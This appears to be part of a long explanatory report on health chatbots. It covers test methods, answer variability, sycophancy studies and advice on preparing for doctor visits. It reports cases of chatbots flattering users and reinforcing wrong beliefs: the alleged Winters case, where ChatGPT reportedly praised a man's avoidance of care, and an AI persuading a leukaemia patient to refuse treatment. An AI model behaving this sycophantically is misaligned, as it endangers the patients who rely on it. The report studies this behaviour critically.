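Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which the chatbot can ask questions and receive prewritten answers. *SIM-UT* (2026), published in October, uses simulated patients instead. It applies the method to three WhatsApp health services in India, South Africa and Kenya, in several languages and with users who are sometimes deliberately difficult. It compares ChatGPT and Claude with MedGemma, an open medical model, over more than 5,000 turns of conversation. These conversations are much closer to real use than a single exam question. But in the Oxford experiment, simulated patients did far better than real ones, so a chatbot that passes such a test may still fail with real patients.

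Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* mentions plans to study children's care, medication safety and languages other than English. Children's care is an important gap because a sick child can get worse quickly and a parent has to describe the symptoms.

### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, says that over several weeks ChatGPT talked him out of getting care. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July, though the complaint is dated 21 July. The following account is his, taken from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote. No court has established that it is true.

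Winters, who is 55, had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. At first, its answers advised him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that these reminders became rarer as he used ChatGPT more, and that by spring 2025 it was recommending doses of supplements.

In early June 2025, he had two dizzy spells, the second while he was preaching. Emergency workers examined him at the church and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. When he asked for help, the chatbot allegedly explained how to get back to his chair and didn't tell him to seek care.

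He told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and it allegedly replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave". The worry in the Mount Sinai test was that a friend's reassurance might sway a chatbot. Here the friends were urging him to get care, and the chatbot allegedly supported his wish to stay at home, which would be sycophancy.

Hours before the emergency, Winters mentioned a tender spot in his groin, and ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "not something dangerous". On 13 July he called an ambulance because he had chest pain and shortness of breath. Doctors found large clots in both lungs. According to the complaint, they attributed the clots to his lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. They also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms.

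Those two medical opinions point to different mistakes. If the clots formed because he spent weeks in a recliner, the advice to rest did more harm. If clots were already causing the first dizzy spells, resting can't have caused those clots, and the delay in finding them did more harm. The emergency workers' visit complicates the case either way, because they could examine him and also failed to recognise a clot.

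### What Winters wants from the court

Winters is asking for damages and for orders requiring OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment and automatically end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, and to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe.

Some of these remedies could also cause harm. If a chatbot ends the conversation without first telling the user to call an ambulance, a frightened person may be left without guidance. Refusing to discuss any possible diagnosis would prevent bad reassurance, but it would also prevent useful warnings, such as that a symptom might be a blood clot. An audit is easier to defend, although the dispute over the Mount Sinai test shows that its results would depend heavily on which cases the auditors chose and how they scored them.

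OpenAI says its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals, CBS News reported. In *AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advised companies to treat the suit as an early warning and review their safeguards. California has grouped several other lawsuits over GPT-4o into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. As of early December, there were no reports of a ruling in Winters's case or of it being added to that group.

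### Why one case cannot give an error rate

Calculating how often ChatGPT misses emergencies requires both the number it missed and the total number in which people asked it for advice. The lawsuit alleges one miss and doesn't give a total. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that one in 1,000 of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week has an emergency. Missing 1% of these emergencies would mean 3,000 misses a week, missing half would mean 150,000, and a single lawsuit is compatible with either rate.

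The case also came to public attention because it went badly, whereas someone whom ChatGPT sent to hospital in time has no reason to sue. If its quotations are accurate, the complaint can show how such a failure might happen. Over hundreds of messages, the patient and the chatbot can both start treating an early guess as an established diagnosis. The Mount Sinai researchers started a new conversation for every question, so their test could not have detected this.

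### When a chatbot gets someone to hospital in time

Tests on written cases provide some evidence that chatbots can recognise the condition that nearly killed Winters. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's health advice service. Both chatbots chose the emergency department in all five emergencies, which included a pulmonary embolism, a stroke and sepsis. The NHS checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and suggested a call with a nurse. But both chatbots recommended more urgent care than necessary for a kidney infection that the NHS checker assessed correctly.

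Five cases are too few for a reliable comparison. A short vignette also presents the relevant symptoms together, whereas Winters reported his over several weeks, among many other symptoms. Still, the result shows that ChatGPT can give better advice than an official alternative, and a patient who would otherwise have used that alternative might benefit.

ChatGPT has so many users that it has very likely sent some people to hospital in time. Hospitals could compare these cases with the harmful ones by asking every patient with a pulmonary embolism whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it advised and how long they then waited. They would also need to ask patients who hadn't used a chatbot how long they waited, because some of them delay getting care too. Even then, the hospitals would miss anyone who died at home.

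## Why the same question can get different answers

ChatGPT's answer to a medical question can change for four main reasons: it picks words partly at random, the user words the question differently, the model is given different information, or OpenAI has changed the model. When researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions twice in July 2026, its advice usually stayed the same, but it also repeated most of its mistakes. So getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that the answer is right.

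### The heart grade that moved between F and B

The best-known example is Geoffrey Fowler's January 2026 test for the Washington Post. ChatGPT Health graded his heart health F, then D. When he asked again, he got a C, and on further attempts the grade ranged from F to B, according to his column in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Across conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his age, gender and some recent vital signs. It had access to his blood tests but did not always use them.

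Fowler's doctor told him he did not deserve an F. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who had called the assessment baseless, said the randomness was "totally unacceptable". He warned that it could frighten some people and falsely reassure some who were unhealthy.

OpenAI told Fowler it could not reproduce such wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make answers more stable before the general release. Claude, a competing chatbot from Anthropic, gave him grades between C and B−.

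This was one man's test, and his question left room for some variation. Doctors have no standard A-to-F scale for heart health, so the model had to make one up each time. Losing track of his age is harder to excuse, because age is one of the main risk factors for a heart attack.

Since then, OpenAI has replaced the model several times and dropped the separate health space. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI told reporters at the July launch that it was now evaluating answers that draw on connected data. In its launch text, OpenAI mentions extensive testing by physicians but gives no figure for how much answers vary between attempts, so it is unclear whether Fowler would get more consistent grades today.

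### Random choice among likely words

Suppose a woman asks about a cough that has lasted ten days, and the reply so far is "I would". Using invented numbers, say the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "see", as in "see a doctor", a probability of 0.4. About four in ten attempts will then recommend seeing a doctor. The rest of the answer will usually support whichever word was chosen, so either version can sound well reasoned.

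Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the woman's chance of being told to wait rises from 60% to

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%

A lower temperature setting makes answers more similar, but the most likely word can still be wrong. Users can't change this setting in ChatGPT's ordinary interface.

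Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, measured how consistently 22 OpenAI models answer the same question. They took 45 real cases that people had described online and gave each one to every model ten times, with identical wording. The models had to choose between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and staying at home. For one of the two emergencies, GPT-5 chose emergency care in eight of ten attempts without reasoning and in seven of ten with it. Whether a patient was told to seek emergency care would therefore have depended on chance.

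Consistency differed greatly between models and did not improve steadily over time. The model o4-mini-high was right in some attempts and wrong in others for 20 of the 45 cases, while GPT-4.5 did this for none.

Web search can add to the variation because the model may read different pages each time. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a paper on automated triage, a language model with web search changed its advice for 13 of 50 cases over ten attempts. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 the same health questions three times with web search on. On average, two answers to the same question shared only about 17% to 18% of their cited pages. Different pages can still support the same advice, and the answers' medical content overlapped much more than their sources did.

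The most recent figures for ChatGPT are more reassuring. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5 twice in July. Two physicians judged that both answers would lead a patient to do the same thing in 94% of cases. In eight of the other nine, the difference could have changed what the patient did, and in one the answers contradicted each other. Agreement would probably be lower if each question were asked ten times, since each extra attempt is another chance for the advice to change.

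### Changes in wording and sycophancy

A person might ask "What could this headache be?" or "Is this just a tension headache?" about the same pain, but the second question makes the chatbot more likely to give that explanation and encourages it to agree with the user.

TechRadar's *‘A confident answer isn’t the same as a correct one’* describes a woman it calls Claire, who uploaded a photo of a growth on her nose to ChatGPT while waiting to see a dermatologist. ChatGPT told her it was either skin cancer or something harmless. When she asked whether it could just be a wart, ChatGPT said it could. The second answer doesn't contradict the first, because a wart is harmless, but a frightened person could easily read it as confirmation that the growth was a wart. If she had asked about melanoma, she might have got a yes too. The article doesn't identify the growth.

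Researchers can test for sycophancy by keeping the symptoms fixed and changing only what the patient believes. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,391 cases. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on having a particular condition, without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong belief as their leading diagnosis 23.2% of the time. The rate rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing.

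GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the nine, answered free ChatGPT users from August to early October. It did better than most of the others, adopting a plausible but wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations and an invented disease in 2.8%. Yet its leading diagnosis changed in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible diagnosis, often to one that neither side had put first.

Sycophancy probably doesn't explain all of those changes, and some may be ordinary instability. Even when the patient asked only a neutral follow-up question, Luna abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated with its highest confidence. Pressure towards a plausible wrong diagnosis still reduced Luna's accuracy on exam-style cases by about 12 percentage points.

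Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations when the patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting a disease. A user who asks "are you sure?" to check a diagnosis may therefore get a different answer only because they questioned the first one.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five open models. The models gave in to a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it was part of the first question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after a correct answer. The questions had established answers on US government health websites, and the user objected only once. Manoranjan and colleagues used diagnostic cases, many of them very hard, and three rounds of pressure, so it makes sense that their models gave in more often.

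Ping and colleagues also found that models were more likely to accept a false claim when the user's first question included fake sources. When the user presented fake sources after the model had answered, the model was less likely to accept the claim, perhaps because it examined the sources more closely at that point. The odds of a model changing a correct answer were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was an ordinary person.

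Neither team tested real patients, and Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning. But they describe a real case that shows the danger. An AI convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited disagreed with the AI, but he still refused treatment until it was too late.

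### Earlier conversation and connected data

A user who types "should I worry about this headache?" after an hour of chatting about deadlines may get advice on stress. The same question should get a more urgent answer if the user has just mentioned a fall and a blood-thinning drug. This variation is desirable, because a doctor would also answer the two patients differently.

Context becomes a problem when it is wrong or the model uses it unreliably. In the Mount Sinai triage test, relatives' remarks changed some recommendations even though the symptoms stayed the same. ChatGPT can also create memories from health conversations and use them later, so an early guess may influence an answer weeks afterwards. A user can avoid this with a Temporary Chat, which doesn't create memories.

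Mistakes also tend to cluster within a conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, a wrong answer was up to 6.1 times as likely after another wrong answer as after a correct one. The model may have been building on its own mistake. But some patients ask harder questions than others, so a model could get several answers wrong in the same conversation even if none affected the next.

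Connected records give the model more information, but also more that it can weigh differently each time, as happened with Fowler's blood tests. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI system that reviewed each British patient's medications ten times. Only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent scores. The system's task resembles asking a chatbot to check a long medication list, though the system was not ChatGPT Health.

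### Model updates and different plans

Suppose a couple with the same symptoms had both asked ChatGPT about them on 1 August, he on the free plan and she on Plus. Their answers would have come from two different models, and if he had asked again a week later, his answer would have come from a third. None of the three answers would have included a warning that another model might answer differently.

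Some of these changes are improvements. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that the share of health answers with a suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The figure comes from OpenAI's own automated monitoring and doesn't show how common the problems were to begin with. It could be a fall from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%.

The Health feature seems to matter less than the model. Pu and colleagues put patients' questions to GPT-5.3 in ordinary ChatGPT and, in August, in ChatGPT Health with no records connected. The medical content of answers differed between the two services about as much as it did between repeated answers from the same service. Health did not activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about someone other than the person asking. A parent asking about a child may therefore get an ordinary ChatGPT answer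 even after selecting Health.

Answers from OpenAI's developer interface differed more, especially in length, formatting and how often they invited the user to continue. Some of these differences reversed with GPT-5.4. Most researchers use this interface because it lets them ask thousands of questions automatically, so their results may not match what patients see.

### The worst of several answers

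An average score can hide an occasional terrible answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations with physician-written marking criteria, therefore also includes a "worst of *k*" score. The testers collect several answers to the same question and calculate the expected lowest score among *k* of them.

Suppose a model answers a question about chest pain four times and scores 80, 80, 80 and 40 (the scores are invented). Its average is 70. There are six ways to choose two of the four answers, and three of them include the 40, so the worst-of-two score is

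(3 × 40 + 3 × 80) / 6 = 60

The worst of four answers to the same question scored 40. This matters even for people who ask only once, because if four people each ask the question, one of them gets that worst answer.

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, worst-case scores on HealthBench are a third lower than average scores, so a model that averages 60% would score 40% at worst. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same worst-case measure to ten answers for each of 60 cases. Scores fell by about a third for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and by two-thirds for Google's Gemini 2.5.

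These results show that the models of 2025 were much less reliable than their average scores suggested, but not how often an answer was dangerous. The worst score among *k* answers can't rise as *k* grows, so even a good model will look worse if testers collect enough answers.

### What happens when someone asks five times

If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient 10% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that five answers are all free of false reassurance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance of at least one false reassurance is therefore

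1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

This matters most for a frightened person who keeps asking until a comforting answer appears. With enough attempts, one almost certainly will.

But real errors are not independent. All five answers come from the same model, with the same training and usually the same missing facts. If the man with chest pain doesn't mention his knee operation, none of the five answers can take it into account unless it is in his connected records. At the opposite extreme from random errors, a model might always give false reassurance on one question in ten and never on the rest. Its overall error rate would be the same, but asking five times would have a very different result:

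| Five answers to one question | Random errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one falsely reassures | 41% | 10% |
| Most of them falsely reassure | 1% | 10% |

With random errors, the patient could go by the majority and would rarely be misled. With fixed errors, asking again would be useless.

ChatGPT appears to be closer to the second case. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically unacceptable answers to 18 of the 150 questions in the first round and 20 in the second. If the errors had been independent, about two questions would have received unacceptable answers both times. The agreement the researchers report between rounds implies that about 15 did. So when the first answer was unacceptable, the second was too more than 80% of the time.

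Kopka and colleagues found the same thing when they took the most common of ten recommendations for each case. This lowered the models' accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average. Choosing the least urgent of the ten raised accuracy by four points, because most of the models' errors were too cautious. The researchers warn patients against doing this, since it could miss an emergency. The test cases included only two emergencies, and GPT-5 would have missed one of them this way.

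Their results also show that a model can be consistent and wrong. GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave very stable advice, with an agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it never recommended staying at home in 130 attempts at the 13 cases where that was the right advice. A user who asked it repeatedly about a minor complaint could have been reassured by the consistent answers and made an unnecessary appointment.

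### Doctors disagree too

Two doctors can also give the same patient different opinions. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI models with 137 primary-care physicians surveyed in 2017. The physicians had read about the same two patients, both smokers with obesity and high blood pressure. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen preventive measures, such as cancer screening or advice on diet.

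For a short visit, the physicians' ratings varied more than the models', with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points compared with about 0.5. With more time, the physicians agreed more closely, but the models' ratings still varied about half as much as theirs.

The comparison is about priorities in preventive care, where several choices may be reasonable, not diagnosis. It also compares 137 different physicians with models that each played 137 imaginary doctors, so it doesn't show whether one physician would give the same answer twice. The models' agreement also had a drawback. In the short visits, 38% of physicians were likely to bring up diet, exercise or weight, compared with 8.8% of the simulated doctors, although such advice can add years to a patient's life. Because the physicians disagreed, at least some patients would have received that advice.

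How much experts disagree depends on the task. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts who rated AI answers about mental health agreed poorly on every criterion, and least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The two physicians in the study by Xiao and colleagues agreed closely, but they had practised together with a detailed marking scheme, and the team had already removed questions without a settled answer. Patients' questions often have no settled answer, so some of the variation people notice in a chatbot's advice would also appear if they asked several doctors.

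A second doctor can examine the patient again, ask a question the first one missed and order another test. But a patient who types the same words into ChatGPT again gives it no new information about their body.

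## How to use an AI explanation to prepare for a doctor's visit

Doctors who advise patients on chatbots mostly recommend using them in the days before an appointment to organize symptoms and prepare questions. Their recommendations amount to six steps: checking for an emergency, giving the chatbot the full facts, asking it for possible explanations and questions, comparing its reply with the original record, showing the doctor the conversation, and waiting until the visit to change any treatment. Doctors disagree about using chatbots for test results and about how much personal data to share. The advice also assumes that the patient can get an appointment, but many people who ask a chatbot can't get one.

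### Rule out an emergency first

The Associated Press guide that PBS published in March tells people with chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache to skip the chatbot and get medical care immediately. Cedars-Sinai's *How to Use AI Before Your Doctor Visit* (2026) adds signs of stroke, heavy bleeding, major injury and severe allergic reactions. Typing symptoms into a chatbot takes time, and the reply may be falsely reassuring, as it often was in Mount Sinai's asthma cases.

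Such a list helps only people who recognise their own symptom on it. TIME's *9 Doctor-Approved Ways to Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (Haupt, 2025) describes Lance Johnson, a 17-year-old from Phoenix who woke with severe pain in his lower right side and blamed it on pizza and ice cream. Five hours later he asked ChatGPT whether it was just his stomach. The chatbot suggested appendicitis and told him to get checked, and he needed immediate surgery. Under the hospitals' rule he should not have consulted it, but its guess was better than his own. It seems sensible for patients to follow a chatbot's advice to go to hospital, but never to let its reassurance override a red-flag symptom.

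Sakalić would also skip AI for the results of important diagnostic or screening tests, such as those for a suspected serious disease. Sakalić argues that a chatbot will offer a range of worst cases and cause needless panic, while a doctor can put the result in perspective straight away. That works only if the doctor is available when the patient sees the result. *How to use AI to prepare for a doctor’s visit* (2026) reports that patients at the University of Rochester's health system can see most results as soon as they are final, sometimes before the doctor has looked at them.

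### What to tell the chatbot

A useful question includes the patient's age, sex, existing conditions, medicines and exact test values. Sakalić points out that a question like "Is this bad?" gets a vague answer. Jordan Dale of Houston Methodist has read patients' chats and noticed that they forgot to list all their medications, Benton reported. That list should include supplements and over-the-counter medicines.

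An exact test result includes its unit and the laboratory's normal range, because both vary. A vitamin B12 level of 1,669 nanograms per litre equals about 1,230 picomoles per litre, so a number without a unit could refer to two different levels.

Patients can't always tell which facts matter, so several doctors suggest having the chatbot ask questions. Alen Voskanian, a primary-care physician at Cedars-Sinai, recommends telling it to ask ten before it answers. Michael Turken, of the University of California, San Francisco, suggests a similar prompt in Bajaj's *Five tips when consulting ‘Dr’ ChatGPT* (2025), and warns that the chatbot probably won't repeat a question the user skips. Google's symptom-checker study supports this advice, because the versions that drew out more information were more accurate.

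### How much personal data to share

More detail improves the answer, but it also gives a technology company more of the patient's medical history. In the Associated Press guide, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, and others recommend giving as many details as possible. In the same guide, Lloyd Minor of Stanford warns that uploading a medical chart is very different from handing it to a new doctor, because the privacy standards are different. Dale says patients may want to think twice about sharing records even if doing so would get them better recommendations. Cedars-Sinai goes further and tells patients not to share identifiable medical records at all, which would rule out using the main feature of ChatGPT Health.

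OpenAI has since loosened its July promise not to train its models on conversations that draw on connected records. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, the company may use such conversations to improve its models, but users can turn this off under Data Controls. OpenAI still doesn't train its foundation models on the records themselves. Brad Malin, who teaches biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University, had pointed out in August that companies can change their privacy terms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*.

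Sakalić passes on a warning from Slovenia's information commissioner that popular AI providers often process Europeans' personal data outside the EU, where protection may be much weaker.

As a compromise, patients can type in the relevant results, diagnoses and medicines without a name, address or record number. This gives the chatbot most of what it needs to answer a single question, but it can't use connected records to fill in what the patient forgets. In a poll by the health research group KFF, 41% of those who used AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information, and most of them were worried about its privacy (KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026).

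### What to ask for

Sakalić advises asking the AI "Which questions should I ask my doctor?" instead of "What should I do?", so the doctor still makes the decision. Cedars-Sinai suggests asking for the three most important questions, which suits a short visit.

A question to a chatbot should be worded neutrally, because chatbots tend to agree with the user. Adeel Khan, a cancer specialist in Texas, deliberately slanted a question by asking ChatGPT why chemotherapy was preferred to immunotherapy for a certain cancer, and it listed the advantages of chemotherapy. He told Haupt that a better question would ask which treatment is preferred and what the pros and cons of each are.

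Doctors disagree more about whether to ask for possible diagnoses. Conrad Gleber, an internist at the University of Rochester, says that trying to settle on a diagnosis beforehand can change how patients describe their symptoms. For example, a man who has read that his chest pain is reflux might mention the burning and leave out the breathlessness. Gleber and his colleague Kathleen Fear would have patients use the chatbot only for narrow tasks, such as organising questions or explaining a term, and take new symptoms and test results to a professional. Cedars-Sinai also considers AI poorly suited to interpreting test results, whereas Sakalić calls it an excellent translator of routine lab reports.

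The American Medical Association put the question to doctors in a survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* gives these figures (the remaining physicians had no strong feelings):

| Patients use AI for | Would sometimes or definitely want this | Would rarely or never want this |
|---|---|---|
| Medications and side effects | 68% | 17% |
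| General health questions | 64% | 15% |
| Lab results | 43% | 37% |
| New symptoms before a visit | 40% | 35% |
| Second opinions | 37% | 40% |
| Radiology reports and images | 31% | 46% |
| Pathology results | 31% | 49% |

Doctors are almost evenly split on using AI to interpret lab results, perhaps because "interpreting" can mean two things. It can mean explaining what a test such as ferritin measures, which is textbook knowledge and the same for everyone, or explaining what a raised ferritin means for a particular woman, which depends on the rest of her health.

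### From a lab report to a list of questions

Tish Weinstock, a wellness columnist, described such a case in W Magazine's *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (2026). Her ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was 203.73 micrograms per litre, and anything over 150 counted as high. Her vitamin B12 was 1,669 nanograms per litre, more than double the normal level. Her doctor was offline that weekend, so she asked ChatGPT why both were so high and whether something was "terribly wrong" with her. It replied that the combination can point to liver disease, chronic inflammation, certain blood disorders and, less commonly, some cancers, and it also mentioned heavy drinking.

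These are real possibilities, but Weinstock had left out a more ordinary one. She was taking many supplements and had had a vitamin infusion two weeks earlier. She mentioned this only when ChatGPT asked her age, her sex and what she was taking. If she had closed the app after the first reply, she would have spent the weekend worrying about cancer.

A better first message might have been:

> I am a [age]-year-old woman. My ferritin is 203.73 µg/l (the lab's upper limit is 150) and my vitamin B12 is 1,669 ng/l. I take [supplements and doses] and had a vitamin infusion two weeks ago. I drink [number] units of alcohol a week. What could explain each result, and what should I ask my doctor? Before you answer, ask me for anything else you need.

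A useful reply would deal with the two results separately. The infusion and supplements are a likely reason for the high B12 if they contained that vitamin. Weinstock wasn't sure what was in the infusion, so the reply should suggest asking the clinic for the ingredients. The high ferritin is harder to explain, because inflammation, infection, alcohol and liver disease can raise it, as well as too much iron. A second blood test, transferrin saturation, helps to tell these causes apart. The reply should also mention that her ferritin was only about a third above the limit.

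ChatGPT eventually covered some of this. It attributed the B12 result to the infusion and said the ferritin was only slightly raised and probably reflected mild inflammation. The inflammation was a guess, because none of the results she mentioned measured it.

From a reply like this, she could take the following questions to her doctor:

- Could the infusion explain my B12, and when should we repeat the test?
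- Was my ferritin high in earlier tests?
- Do I need other tests, such as transferrin saturation or liver tests?
- Should I stop any of my supplements?
- If I'm not short of iron, what else could be making my hair fall out?

The last question is about the reason for the blood test. Weinstock booked it because her hair was shedding and her facialist had asked about her iron levels. By her account, the shedding didn't come up again in the chat.

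Her doctor can examine her, order the missing tests and decide whether a slightly high ferritin needs any action. Patients may eventually get such a list of questions automatically. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models can write questions for the clinician directly from a patient's records.

### Check the reply, then show the doctor

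The patient should compare any AI summary with the original report before taking it to the appointment. Rochester and Cedars-Sinai advise this for lists of symptoms, and OpenAI tells users to check important details against the source. Without this check, a wrong date or a medicine the patient no longer takes could end up in the doctor's notes.

Wachter sometimes puts the same information into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and feels more secure when they agree. Two different models probably share fewer mistakes than two answers from the same model, but if Weinstock hadn't mentioned the infusion to either, both could have missed it. Turken suggests having a chatbot criticise its first answer and then reconcile that answer with the criticism. This is riskier than comparing two models, because Manoranjan and colleagues found that mild doubt alone often made models change their leading diagnosis.

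At the appointment, Dale wants patients to describe their whole interaction with the AI, especially if its diagnosis differs from his. But in a survey by Zocdoc, a medical appointment booking company, 23% of patients said they had hidden their AI use from a doctor and another 24% said they would, most often for fear of judgement. In the AMA survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients mentioned it. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, says in Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* that he would rather know how AI has shaped a patient's thinking.

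Gleber's concern about early diagnoses suggests that it makes sense for patients to describe the problem in their own words before showing the doctor the chat. The doctor then hears an account less influenced by any diagnosis the chatbot suggested, and can still see what the patient told it.

### Leave treatment alone until then

Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, has had patients who used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Stopping this medication because of a chatbot's answer is particularly dangerous because people can't feel their cholesterol rising and may have no symptoms until they have a heart attack or a stroke.

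Rodman accepts that a patient whose treatment isn't working might upload the paperwork and ask what else the problem could be, but says nobody should act on the answer without talking to a health professional. Catherine Shuster Bruce, a doctor and editor at the medical publisher BMJ Group, told Weinstock that people shouldn't use ChatGPT to guide treatment decisions because it isn't regulated as a medical device. Many doctors would give some of the same advice the chatbot gave Weinstock, such as drinking less and eating more fibre. Talking to a health professional first matters most for decisions about prescribed medicines and planned procedures.

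### What happens in the consulting room

Doctors often say that AI makes visits longer. In Zocdoc's February survey of 1,000 US healthcare providers, 63% said it added time to appointments and 83% had had to correct misinformation from AI. But 77% also said that patients who used it asked more thoughtful questions. Zocdoc earns money from appointments, so it has an interest in presenting AI as a way to prepare for them. *信医生，还是信AI?* (2026), a survey led by Fudan University, reports similarly mixed views among 75 doctors in China, most of them in community health centres. About 55% said AI gave them more to explain, and 41% said it made communication more efficient.

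*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in China that randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first using PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations were shorter for patients who used PreA on their own, averaging 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The PreA patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, rating this 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

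The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports that the doctor saved about 76 seconds, but that the patient had spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. The reports for the other patients contained only their age and sex, so part of the benefit may have come just from giving the specialist a history in advance. PreA also differs from ChatGPT Health because it gave the specialist an organised report before the visit, whereas a patient with a ChatGPT conversation usually has to explain it during the visit.

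Patients and doctors can also judge the same visit differently. In the experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot rated the doctor's communication lower and were less satisfied, while doctors found these patients clearer and better prepared. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have raised patients' expectations of how much the doctor would explain. Access to the chatbot did not meaningfully change whether patients bought the prescribed medicines or completed the tests.

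How a chatbot prepares people seems to matter too. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a control chatbot with a Gemini-based assistant that led patients through the preparation step by step. Patients who used the step-by-step assistant felt better prepared and more confident about the visit. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of 25 patients in China, 18 said that language models had helped them describe their symptoms accurately, which is useful when a visit lasts only a few minutes. One had learned to tell the doctor about changes in the fluid from a wound.

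Doctors can react very differently to a patient who arrives with an AI diagnosis. When Goldman's patients respond to his recommendations by saying they will ask AI, he thinks, "Then why are you here?" Voskanian had expected firm requests for irrelevant tests and was "very pleasantly surprised" by how well informed patients were. Rejection seems rare. When AI advice conflicted with their own judgement, 48% of the doctors in the Fudan survey said they discussed it further with the patient and 20% said they explained the difference in detail. Only two of the 75 said they dismissed it. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference tools to clinicians, 56% of doctors and nurses said they reviewed what patients brought and explained how it compared with the evidence. These are the clinicians' own accounts, and few would admit to dismissing a patient.

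### When there is no appointment to prepare for

A list of questions for a doctor is little help to people who can't see one. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health information gave the cost of care as a major reason, and 18% gave having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave this lack of access as a major reason. TechTarget's totals, which also include people who called these minor reasons, are 46% for cost and 44% for access. Zocdoc cites an average US wait of more than 31 days for an appointment.

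KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. Some of them presumably had questions that didn't need a doctor, so this figure overstates how much care people missed. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) gives a more direct figure from a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said its answers had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made. West Health projects this to 14 million Americans, but 14% of the 66 million users it reports would be about nine million. Some of these visits may have been unnecessary, and the survey doesn't show how many people came to harm.

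The same survey suggests that the doctors' advice suits most users, because 84% still saw a provider and more than half did research before or after a visit. It suits the poorest users least, since 32% of those earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

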